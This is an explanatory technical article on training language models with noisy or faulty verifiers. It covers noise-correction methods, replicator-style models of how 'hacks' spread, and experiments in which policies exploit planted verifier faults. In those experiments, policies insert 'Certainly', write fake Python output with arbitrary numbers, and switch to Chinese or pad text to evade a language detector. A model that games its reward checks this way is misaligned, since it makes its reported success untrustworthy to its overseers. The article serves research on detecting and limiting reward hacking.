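The correction removes the bias but increases the variance, because it divides by J. If FPR and FNR are both 0.4, the surrogate rewards are 3 and −2, while the true reward is 1 or 0. Their variance for a given response is 6, compared with at most 0.33 in the previous example. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed by a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The bound grows as 1/det(C)², which equals 1/J² when there are two reward levels. Angluin and Laird found the same dependence on J for uniform flips.

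When rewards have three or more levels, random noise can reverse the order of two responses, and the correction can restore it. Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2, and a verifier misreads a true 2 as 0 in 60% of cases. A response that deserves 2 then earns 0.8 on average, less than one that deserves 1, so training favours the worse response. The surrogate restores the order by counting an observed 2 as 5. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards and also notes that such noise can change which policy is optimal. With only two levels, random noise cannot reverse the order unless J is negative.

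Wang and colleagues tested the correction on simple control tasks and Atari games. In CartPole, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200, and the noise turns some of these rewards into −1. At a high noise setting, an agent trained with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, scored 17.2 with the noisy rewards and 185.8 with the corrected ones. The likely reason is that once noise flips more than half of the rewards, the average reward per step is negative, so the agent does best to drop the pole early. On five Atari games with 10% noise, the correction improved PPO's scores by an average of 70.4% with known error rates and 84.6% with estimated ones. The benefit was uneven, and on Alien the correction with known rates slightly lowered the score.

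A constant shift in reward matters in CartPole because the agent controls how many rewards it collects. In RLVR, each response usually gets a single verdict, and GRPO already cancels any constant shift, so the correction has much less to fix.

### Two corrections for language models

Cai and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their backward correction uses the surrogate reward above, so it has to know both FPR and FNR. Their forward correction needs only the FNR. It multiplies the direction that would make a response more probable by a weight:

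accepted: FNR

rejected: FNR − 1

With an FNR of 0.2, accepted responses get a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. The average weight of a correct response is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the FPR is 0.1, the average weight of a wrong response is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the policy therefore learns only by making wrong responses less probable, which makes correct ones more probable because the probabilities must sum to 1. The unknown FPR affects the size of the step but not its average direction.

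The backward correction's reward always equals the forward correction's weight divided by J, plus 1. In the example, 0.2/0.7 + 1 = 9/7 and −0.8/0.7 + 1 = −1/7. Adding a constant doesn't change the average update, and dividing by J enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor. The forward correction has lower variance because it takes smaller steps, and it extracts no more information from the verdicts.

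The same argument applies to uncorrected rewards. They differ from the forward weight only by a constant, so the average update still points in the right direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that standard GRPO would cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Their version therefore uses a fixed or slowly changing scale, and the forward correction doesn't subtract the group mean. This changes the update for unanimous groups. If the verifier rejects all eight rollouts, standard GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction gives each rollout a weight of −0.8 and pushes the policy away from it.

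Cai and colleagues report that, in experiments with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training with clean rewards. They also tested the untrained model and training with uncorrected noisy rewards, but not uncorrected rewards without GRPO's normalisation. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of knowing the error rates from that of leaving out the normalisation. The forward correction performed almost equally well when given wrong FNR values between 0.1 and 0.3, as one would expect if the exact constant matters little.

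Other results suggest that the uncorrected runs had problems beyond a weaker signal. After training with uncorrected noisy rewards, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, it stayed at about 74%. If the noise was at its usual level, J was 0.7, which should slow learning but doesn't explain why the model lost unrelated abilities. Cai and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

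They also tested the forward correction on real false negatives. A rule-based checker gave the rewards, and a small judge called TinyV re-examined about 10% of the responses the checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 40 responses and TinyV overturns one rejection in its 10% sample. That scales to an estimated ten false negatives among 50 correct responses, or a false negative rate of 0.2. This assumes the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

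| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Before training | Checker only | TinyV only | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

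The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals were meant to recover correct answers that the checker had rejected, but on their own they did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models. This may be because TinyV also overturned some correct rejections, which would add false positives. When a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the forward correction's advantage was less consistent, and two of the four models did slightly better with the plain checker.

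### Gains from correcting GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by σ. The losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points mentioned earlier come from these runs, on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH.

| Model and benchmark | FPR, FNR | J | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
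| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

With the same J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4, so J alone is a poor guide to the damage in a run of fixed length. Clipping also mattered. Gupta and Joshi point out that the main runs left it out, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. The correction still helped in that test, except when the clipping was very tight.

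In Dr. GRPO, the correction divides every advantage by J but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty and moves the resting point described earlier back to where clean rewards would put it. A run with uncorrected rewards and a KL weight multiplied by J should behave much the same, because the optimizer largely cancels the overall scale of the loss. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, this would mean lowering the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.007. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why the correction added 11 points for Llama-3.2-1B and took it 5 points above the run with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, but the result could also be due to chance, since they used only one random seed.

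Standard GRPO needs an additional step because dividing by σ cancels the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate what σ would have been with clean rewards by subtracting the variance that the noise adds. For the earlier problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.206. Noise accounts for 0.187 of that, which leaves a clean variance of 0.020. These experiments use five rollouts per prompt, so the estimate will often be far off. When it is negative, the method replaces it with a small positive number.

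The experiments with real reward models give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. By the paper's own algebra, correcting the rewards without adjusting σ should leave GRPO's advantages almost unchanged, so those runs should match the uncorrected ones. With one reward model, however, accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% with it. The paper presents this drop as evidence that σ must also be adjusted, but by the same algebra the correction alone should not have caused it. If chance can produce a gap of 3.7 points, the 2- to 3-point gains in several other comparisons are weak evidence. The largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K.

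### When the learner chooses the examples

In supervised learning, the damage from mislabeling one kind of input is limited by how common that input is. Suppose a spam filter's training labels are wrong for every message from one sender, who accounts for 1% of all mail. A filter that learns this mistake perfectly will misclassify about 1% of future mail, because learning the mistake doesn't make the sender write more often.

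Training a policy can increase the share of its responses that the verifier mislabels. For example, the verifier described earlier accepts every response containing a certain phrase. Only 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, but that share grows during training because those answers are rewarded. Even the malicious noise model does not allow for this growth, because it fixes the adversary's share of the data in advance.

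The corrections cannot prevent this because they use only the verdict. The verifier in this example never rejects a correct answer, so its J is 1 − FPR and the surrogate reward for an accepted response is (1 − FPR)/(1 − FPR) = 1, whatever the FPR. A wrong answer with the phrase therefore still earns as much as a correct answer. Updating the FPR estimate during training would strengthen the exploit. A rejected response gets about −0.01 at an FPR of 0.01 but −1 at an FPR of 0.5, which roughly doubles the reward gap between wrong answers with the phrase and those without it.

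Cai and colleagues express the problem as a covariance between the verifier's errors and the directions in which the policy can move. Among equally correct responses, this covariance adds a term to the average update. If the errors are random, the term is zero and the theory holds. If they follow a phrase or style that the policy can produce more often, the term is a bias that correcting for average error rates cannot remove. Cai and colleagues recommend combining the correction with a more robust verifier in such cases.

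They also tested errors that depend on the format of the response. The FNR was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, and a hash of the text determined each flip. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But the FPR was 0.2 in every format, so J never fell below 0.35 and no kind of wrong answer was rewarded more often than another. The test shows that the corrections can handle false negative rates that vary by format, but it did not include false positives that a policy could learn to exploit. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did not make up for training on wrong answer keys.

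Estimating the error rates raises a similar difficulty. Wang and colleagues observe the reward for the same action repeatedly and take the most common value as the truth. A deterministic checker repeats its mistake every time, so this method would estimate its error rate as zero. El Mansouri and colleagues instead measured their reward models on known solutions, half of which they corrupted by changing numbers or inserting bugs. With 747 correct and 747 corrupted solutions, the error in the estimated J should be at most about 0.11 with 95% confidence. But that bound applies to the corrupted solutions, and a policy in training may make very different mistakes.

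Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, the agent sees a reward that may differ from the true one, and the difference can depend on the situation the agent has brought about. They proved that if nothing restricts the form of the corruption, no agent can guarantee a regret (the shortfall from the best possible result) of less than half the worst possible, because the same observed rewards are compatible with opposite true rewards. An agent that sees high rewards for a phrase behaves the same way whether the phrase is valuable or the verifier is faulty, so it must do badly in one of the two cases. Wang and colleagues assume that the corruption is random, so, as they point out, their own guarantees don't contradict this result.

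Everitt and colleagues examined two ways of limiting the damage. One is to give the agent information about the true reward that doesn't come through the corrupted channel, such as a set of trusted labels. The other is to optimise less hard, for example by choosing at random among many options with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If only a few of those options have high observed rewards because of corruption, a random choice will usually be a good one, whereas the option with the highest observed reward may be corrupted, and the agent would then pick it every time.

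## What happens when false positives follow a feature of the response?

An agent cannot tell from its rewards whether a phrase is valuable or the verifier is faulty, but an experimenter who introduces the fault can. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues trained language models on arithmetic, where a perfect verifier is easy to write, and added known faults to the verifier. Because they still had the correct answers, they could also track the oracle reward, the reward a perfect verifier would give, throughout training.

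### Decimal sums and a faulty checker

The problems come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates exercises along with their answers. Each problem asks the model to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. The model reasons step by step and puts its final answer in a box, and the verifier compares the boxed number with the true result, here 1043.9201. Every training step uses 64 new problems with four rollouts each, and a full run lasts 500 steps. Problems never repeat, so the policy cannot memorise what the verifier accepts on a particular prompt and can only exploit errors that carry over from one problem to the next.

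The main runs used DAPO to train the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Egashira and colleagues set the difficulty so that both models started with an oracle reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with a perfect verifier.

They then introduced several kinds of error. Random errors flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts, either on wrong answers or on correct ones. Format errors rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX code for a displayed formula or, in another version, correct answers that lacked it. Near-miss errors accepted any number within a set percentage of the true result. With a tolerance of 10%, any answer between about 939.5 and 1,148.3 would pass for the sum above. Keyword errors accepted every response that contained a certain word, whatever number was in the box, to imitate judge models that can be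 swayed by a single word.

After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 new problems. The table gives pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random errors, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random errors, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
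| Rejects correct answers without one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true result | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true result | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts every response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts every response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the training curves into three types. In a delay, the oracle reward rises late but reaches about its normal level. In a plateau, the reward stalls below that level. In a collapse, it falls. Random errors and format errors caused delays. False positives tied to near misses or to "Certainly" caused plateaus, and those tied to "python" caused a collapse.

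The OLMo3-7B result does not fit easily into the first category. With half of its correct answers rejected at random, the model finished 13.5 points below the clean run. Gupta and Joshi classify this as a lower endpoint, but a 500-step run is too short to show whether the gap would have closed with more training.

The broad pattern held across three random seeds and for OLMo3-32B, which had only 250 steps of training. It also held for two other algorithms, Dr. GRPO and SAPO, except that one plateau later began to slope downwards.

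### How a plateau forms

The policy trained with the "Certainly" verifier learned to begin its responses with that word and then mostly reasoned as usual. Once all four rollouts for a problem begin with "Certainly", they all pass, and equal rewards produce no update. The policy therefore keeps roughly the skill it had when it started opening nearly every response this way. Unlike with random errors, training for longer cannot help much.

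The plateau reduced Qwen3-1.7B's reliability more than its ability. The model still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, but training no longer pushed it to get each sum right on the first attempt. OLMo3-7B lost more ability, solving 82.6% of the problems at least once, compared with 96.2% after clean training.

Near misses work in a similar way. A slip in a long decimal sum often changes only the later digits, so the result stays well within 10% of the correct answer. The policy can therefore pass the verifier with a roughly correct answer, and the FPR rises close to 1. Most slips already passed under the narrower tolerance, which may be why making it ten times as wide lowered pass@1 by only 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.5 for OLMo3-7B.

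Nothing in the reward keeps the policy's performance at a plateau, so it can also decline. In the exceptional Dr. GRPO run, which used near-miss errors, the oracle reward stayed level until about step 200 and then began to decline slightly. At that point the model was producing more answers that were close but wrong.

### Why one keyword stalls training and another destroys it

The two keyword verifiers differ by a single word, but Qwen3-1.7B ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and at 0.6% with "python". The policy could have exploited both verifiers by adding the keyword to an otherwise normal solution, which is roughly what it did with "Certainly". With "python", it learned to write text that looks like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number in a block marked as output.

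The reward applies to the whole response, so an update makes all of its tokens more likely, not just the keyword. "Certainly" can open almost any solution, and an ordinary attempt at the sum usually follows it. "Python" tends to come with code, so rewarding responses that contain the word also rewards the code. No program ever runs, so the printed result is a guess. Once most responses look like this, correct and wrong ones earn the same reward, and training no longer favours working out the sum.

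The collapse also removed ability the model already had. Qwen3-1.7B solved 86.2% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts before training with the "python" verifier, and 4.0% after.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues suspected that the outcome depends on whether the behaviour that comes with a trigger tends to go with correct answers or with wrong ones. To measure this, they compute what each response's group-relative advantage would be with a perfect verifier, A*(yᵢ). They then average it over the set Sₜ of responses that contain the trigger t:

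C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the responses yᵢ in Sₜ

C(t), the trigger's conditional advantage, is positive if responses with the trigger do better than the other attempts at the same problems and negative if they do worse.

In a group of four rollouts with two correct answers and two wrong ones, the perfect verifier gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. In a second group of four, with one correct answer and three wrong ones, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. A phrase that appears in both correct answers of the first group and in one wrong answer of the second has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 0.58)/3 = +0.47. A phrase that appears in one wrong answer from each group has a conditional advantage of (−1 − 0.58)/2 = −0.79.

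To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues used trigrams, sequences of three tokens, because these identify behaviour more precisely than single tokens. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and listed the trigrams that appeared with a frequency of 5% to 15%. Removing those with numbers or symbols left 149 candidates. Only 30 had a positive conditional advantage, so a keyword chosen at random from this list would have been associated with worse answers four times out of five.

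They trained a separate model for each of the 30 positive trigrams and for a random quarter of the 119 negative ones. In each run, the verifier accepted every response that contained the chosen trigram. These runs lasted up to 300 steps, and 18 of them hit a time limit earlier, partly because collapsing models wrote very long responses. The paper gives four examples, one for each combination of high or low frequency and positive or negative conditional advantage:

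| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Describes each addition as adding a number "to the result" |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in otherwise normal solutions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and never answers |
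| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the sums without the phrase |

The other runs followed the same pattern. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. When the conditional advantage was negative, frequent triggers led to collapse, while rare ones mostly disappeared and training went almost as well as with a clean verifier.

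The initial differences behind these outcomes were small. If every problem had OLMo3-7B's average success rate of about 16%, responses with the trigger would be correct about 26% of the time at a conditional advantage of +0.27 and about 11% of the time at −0.13. The final rewards in these two cases were 0.68 and 0.02, respectively, after a gap of only about 15 points before training.

The rare negative triggers probably disappear because they compete with correct answers. Egashira and colleagues say they disappear because the oracle reward does not reinforce them, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since the faulty verifier rewards every response that contains the trigger. Correct answers earn the same reward, and if most of them lack the phrase, reinforcing them moves the policy towards a style without it. As correct answers become more common, the trigger also loses its advantage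 over a real attempt. A more frequent trigger has a better chance of spreading before this happens. At the start of training, "reason step by" would appear in about 27 of the 64 groups in each step, and "let me verify" in about 14.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the experiment by saying that the loss in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The original paper treats these as two separate factors, and the four examples do not fit a product. As the product increases from −0.017 to −0.008, +0.011 and +0.033, the final reward rises from 0.02 to 0.89, then falls to 0.72 and 0.68.

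Another weakness in the comparison between the two negative examples is that the phrase "reason step by" is part of the prompt. The model earned the reward by copying its instructions, which may have made this trigger unusually easy to exploit, apart from its higher frequency. "Rare" is also relative here, because every trigram in the experiment appeared at least 5% of the time. The results do not show what would happen with a trigger found in one response out of a thousand.

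### Why the average error rate is a poor predictor

The verifier that accepted "reason step by" started with an FPR of about 13% and rejected no correct answers, so its J was about 0.87. After training with it, the model had an oracle reward of 0.02. OLMo3-7B scored 87.4% after training with random errors at an FPR of 50%, which gave a lower J of 0.5.

The sign of J does not predict the direction of learning in these runs either. The "python" verifier rejected no correct answers, so its J never fell below zero. According to the equation in *Rate or Fate?*, which covers only random errors, the policy should have improved or stayed the same, but it collapsed.

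A change to the near-miss verifier shows even more clearly that a lower average false positive rate (FPR) does not necessarily mean a weaker incentive to exploit false positives. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance band, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the true result or only below it. The one-sided band accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, so it starts with a lower FPR. Both versions ended with an FPR close to 1, but the one-sided band left the models with a lower oracle reward, especially OLMo3-7B.

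A numerical example suggests why. Suppose a real attempt is exactly right 40% of the time, slightly too high 30% of the time and slightly too low 30% of the time. The two-sided band accepts all of these, so the policy gains nothing by changing its behaviour. A band that covers only the high side accepts 70%. The policy can raise this to 100% by aiming slightly too high, so training now pushes it away from the correct answer, even though halving the band has cut the FPR from 100% to 50%. Egashira and colleagues likewise attribute the result to a one-sided signal that pushes the model towards over- or underestimation.

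The same verifier can also affect different policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote the word "python" during training, so the "python" verifier made no mistakes on its responses and training went about as well as with a clean verifier. With the "Certainly" verifier, the model plateaued much lower than the base models did, probably because it already produced many correct answers without that opening, so the word was not a sign of better reasoning.

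Near-miss errors caused only plateaus in the base models, but they caused this model to collapse at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.0001. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little pressure to improve. This would explain a plateau better than a collapse.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

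In the main experiments, the trigger always earned a reward. Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted wrong answers containing the trigger only 80% or 50% of the time. With near misses and "Certainly", training improved as this probability fell. With "python" at 80%, training was much slower than normal but no longer ended in complete collapse. Qwen3-1.7B started to collapse, then began to recover after about step 100, but only to a level below the clean run's. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and the training curves were close to those of the clean runs.

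These runs test the earlier argument that the wrong answer with the highest reward matters more than the average error rate. A real attempt initially receives an average reward of about 0.2, because it succeeds about 20% of the time. A throwaway answer in code receives 1, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the verifier. On a simple version of the argument, the policy should start to exploit the trigger in all three cases, because the throwaway answer always receives more than a real attempt. The policy did not do so at 50%, so the simple version is wrong.

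The argument fits the results better if the reward for real attempts can rise during training. A trigger that earns a reward of 0.5 loses its advantage once the policy solves half of the problems, and Qwen3-1.7B only had to become less random to pass that point. Before training, its pass@1 was 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often. OLMo3-7B reached only 28.3% at the lower temperature, so the explanation fits it less well.

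The argument also predicts how the runs should end. Clean training brings Qwen3-1.7B to an 85.6% success rate, so a well-trained policy gets slightly more reward from solving the sums than from a trigger with an average reward of 0.8, and much more than from one with an average of 0.5. This agrees with the slow recovery at 80% and the near-normal curve at 50%. It also implies that the 0.5 trigger would be more dangerous on harder problems. If the best attainable success rate were 40%, the trigger would yield more reward than real attempts even at the end of training. Egashira and colleagues did not test this case.

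Passing wrong answers with the trigger only some of the time has a second effect, which matters once all responses contain the trigger. If these wrong answers always pass, the verifier cannot distinguish them from correct ones, and J among responses with the trigger is zero. If they pass 80% of the time, J is 0.2, and at 50% it is 0.5. Among these responses, the verifier then behaves like one with random errors, so the policy can keep learning, though more slowly. This would explain why the plateaus became less severe.

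Gupta and Joshi instead explain the run at 50% by arguing that the trigger's conditional advantage was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on a perfect verifier's verdicts, so for the same policy it is the same whether the faulty verifier rewards the trigger always, half the time or never.

### When the verifier rejects correct answers

Systematic false negatives did much less damage than systematic false positives, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. The models wrote almost entirely in English at first, so the FNR began close to 1 and the models had hardly any signal to learn from. The FNR fell quickly once the models found a way around the rule, and the oracle reward then rose after a long delay.

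Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify the text. Neither change made the sums less accurate, but the designer of a real verifier would probably not want either side effect.

Avoidable verifier errors can do less harm than random ones. Rejecting half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers at random left it at 80.0%, while rejecting all correct answers that contained a displayed formula left it at 93.0%. The policy could avoid the second kind of rejection by no longer using displayed formulas, but it could not avoid the random rejections.

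Some systematic false negatives prevent the policy from improving. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy receives no useful signal there and can at best remain at a plateau.

### Alternating with a perfect verifier

More training with the same faulty verifier may not help, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional access to a perfect verifier would. They used the faulty verifier for most steps and the perfect one at regular intervals.

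Using a perfect verifier on one step in every ten was enough to turn most of a plateau into a delay. The policy usually kept the trigger, and the faulty verifier's FPR still rose to 1, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so its steps produced no updates, and the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. Once every response contains the trigger, only about 50 steps in a 500-step run are useful.

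With "python", using a perfect verifier on one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required one on every second step. Writing code with a made-up result is incompatible with solving the sum, so the two verifiers rewarded conflicting behavior until the policy found a way to satisfy both. This remedy has limited practical value, because anyone who can use a perfect verifier half of the time has solved much of the original problem.

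Fewer true verdicts may be needed if they are used to correct the updates. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, checked a random quarter of the responses that a faulty verifier had accepted and used the results to make this correction. It raised accuracy on a digit-replacement task to 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without the checks.

### From planted triggers to real verifiers

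Egashira and colleagues' results all come from one arithmetic task, with triggers they chose themselves. This let them isolate the effect of each error, but real verifiers may have several faults at once, and these may depend on the prompt as well as the response. Their tests of combined errors show how hard the result is to predict. Adding format false negatives to the false-positive rules changed little. A verifier that rejected English and rewarded "Certainly" made OLMo3-7B collapse but only delayed Qwen3-1.7B, because answering in Chinese kept it from using the word.

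Planted triggers have also worked outside arithmetic. In rubric training, a judge scores responses against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which policies exploited six of eight biases that researchers had built into such a judge. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied coding tasks whose test suites accept the same wrong programs every time, and found that the share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. Each of those errors applies to only one task, whereas "Certainly" and "python" worked on every problem.

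## How does a small false-positive rate come to dominate training?

The three-token trigger phrases that Egashira and colleagues tested each appeared in at least 5% of the model's responses before training. A much rarer false positive can also take over, because training removes the responses the verifier rejects and keeps the ones it accepts. The outcome depends on how common false positives are compared with correct answers, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

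### Correct, accepted in error, and rejected

Sort the possible responses to a prompt into three groups. G contains the correct responses, H the wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and N the responses that it rejects. Suppose that the verifier accepts every correct response and always gives the same response the same verdict. The groups then stay fixed during training, and only their probabilities change. Moya and colleagues use this split and call the responses in H hacks. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong:

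q = H / (G + H)

Here the letters stand for the probabilities of the groups. A simple model of training is the replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection that *Rate or Fate?* also starts from. A group with probability x and average reward r changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (r − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all responses. G and H both earn 1 and N earns 0, so G and H grow at the same relative rate while N shrinks. The ratio of H to G never changes. Once N has vanished, G and H divide the whole output between them in their original proportion.

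| | Easier prompt | Harder prompt |
|---|---|---|
| G, H and N at the start | 10%, 1%, 89% | 0.1%, 1%, 98.9% |
| FPR at the start | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Hacked share throughout | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Verifier reward, start to end | 11% to 100% | 1.1% to 100% |
| Oracle reward, start to end | 10% to 90.9% | 0.1% to 9.1% |
| FPR at the end | 100% | 100% |

The two prompts start with almost the same false-positive rate, and the policy ends up with perfect verifier reward on both. But its final answers are correct 91% of the time on the easier prompt and only 9% of the time on the harder one.

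The FPR reaches 100% on both prompts because the verifier accepts every remaining wrong answer. A rising FPR therefore does not prove that hacks are displacing correct answers. On the easier prompt, the FPR passes 50% when 83% of responses are already correct, because hacks and rejected wrong answers each make up about 8% of responses by then.

If s is the policy's success rate at the start, the hacked share is

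q = FPR × (1 − s) / (s + FPR × (1 − s))

With an FPR of 1%, q is about 1% when the policy solves half of its attempts, 8% when it solves a tenth, 50% when it solves a hundredth and 91% when it solves a thousandth. Hacks outnumber correct answers once the success rate falls below roughly the FPR. A verifier that works well on moderately hard problems can therefore fail badly at the same FPR on problems at the edge of the policy's ability.

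The hacked share of accepted responses can also rise because a dataset mixes easy and hard prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are like the easier one and half are like the harder one. At the start, 16.5% of all accepted responses are hacks, because most accepted responses come from the easier prompts. By the end, the verifier accepts every response to both kinds of prompt, and the hacked share has tripled to 50% without changing on any single prompt. Moya and colleagues note more generally that the overall share weights each prompt by its acceptance rate.

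This depends on H being a fixed group. If the verifier instead accepted a random 1% of wrong answers, correct answers would slowly come to dominate, even on the harder prompt.

### When the trigger pays more than a real attempt

A policy cannot simply produce more correct answers. It can attempt the problem more often, and some attempts fail. Let G now stand for all real attempts, which succeed 60% of the time, and H for responses with a trigger that always earns a reward. The replicator equation then gives

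d log(H/G)/dt = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

If responses with the trigger start out ten times rarer than real attempts, they become ten times more common after log(100)/0.4, or about 11.5, units of time. If they start out a thousand times rarer, they take about 23 units to reach the same point. Making them a hundred times rarer at the start only doubles the time, because the ratio of these responses to real attempts grows exponentially.

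The size of the gap in reward matters much more. If real attempts succeed 90% of the time, the change from 1:10 to 10:1 takes 46 units instead of 11.5. Real attempts may also improve during training, which narrows the gap and can stop the takeover. This probably happened when Egashira and colleagues rewarded the trigger only half the time. False negatives widen the gap. A verifier that randomly rejects 40% of correct answers gives an average reward of 0.6 even to a policy that solves every problem, so the trigger still has an advantage of 0.4.

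The equation describes averages and leaves out chance. A trigger can spread only if it turns up in a rollout. With the 256 rollouts per step that Egashira and colleagues used, a trigger that occurs in one response in a thousand would appear about once every four steps. One that occurs in one response in ten million would probably never appear in a 500-step run.

### Resampling until the verifier accepts

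The same arithmetic applies without any training. Suppose a program samples responses from a fixed model until the verifier accepts one, then returns it. By Bayes' rule, the returned response is wrong with probability H/(G + H), which is again 9.1% on the easier prompt and 90.9% on the harder one. More sampling makes the program more likely to return something, but doesn't make the returned response more likely to be correct.

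Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to judge whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, accuracy among passing programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

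They also found that false positives become more common as the number of permitted attempts rises, even though each attempt is independent of the last. The tasks were mostly either easy or hard. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later acceptances came from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The same effect raised the hacked share across the mixed dataset above. When Stroebl and colleagues weighted the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. False positives increased much more steeply with more attempts for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

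A stricter verifier can raise the ceiling on accuracy but needs more samples. On the harder prompt, the verifier accepts 1.1% of responses, so an acceptance takes 91 attempts on average. A stricter verifier that accepted half of the correct answers and a tenth of the hacks would cut the hacked share of accepted responses from 91% to 67%, but an acceptance would take 667 attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) credits Dorner and colleagues (2025) with analyzing this trade-off between accuracy and computation. They describe it using the verifier's ROC curve, which relates its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers.

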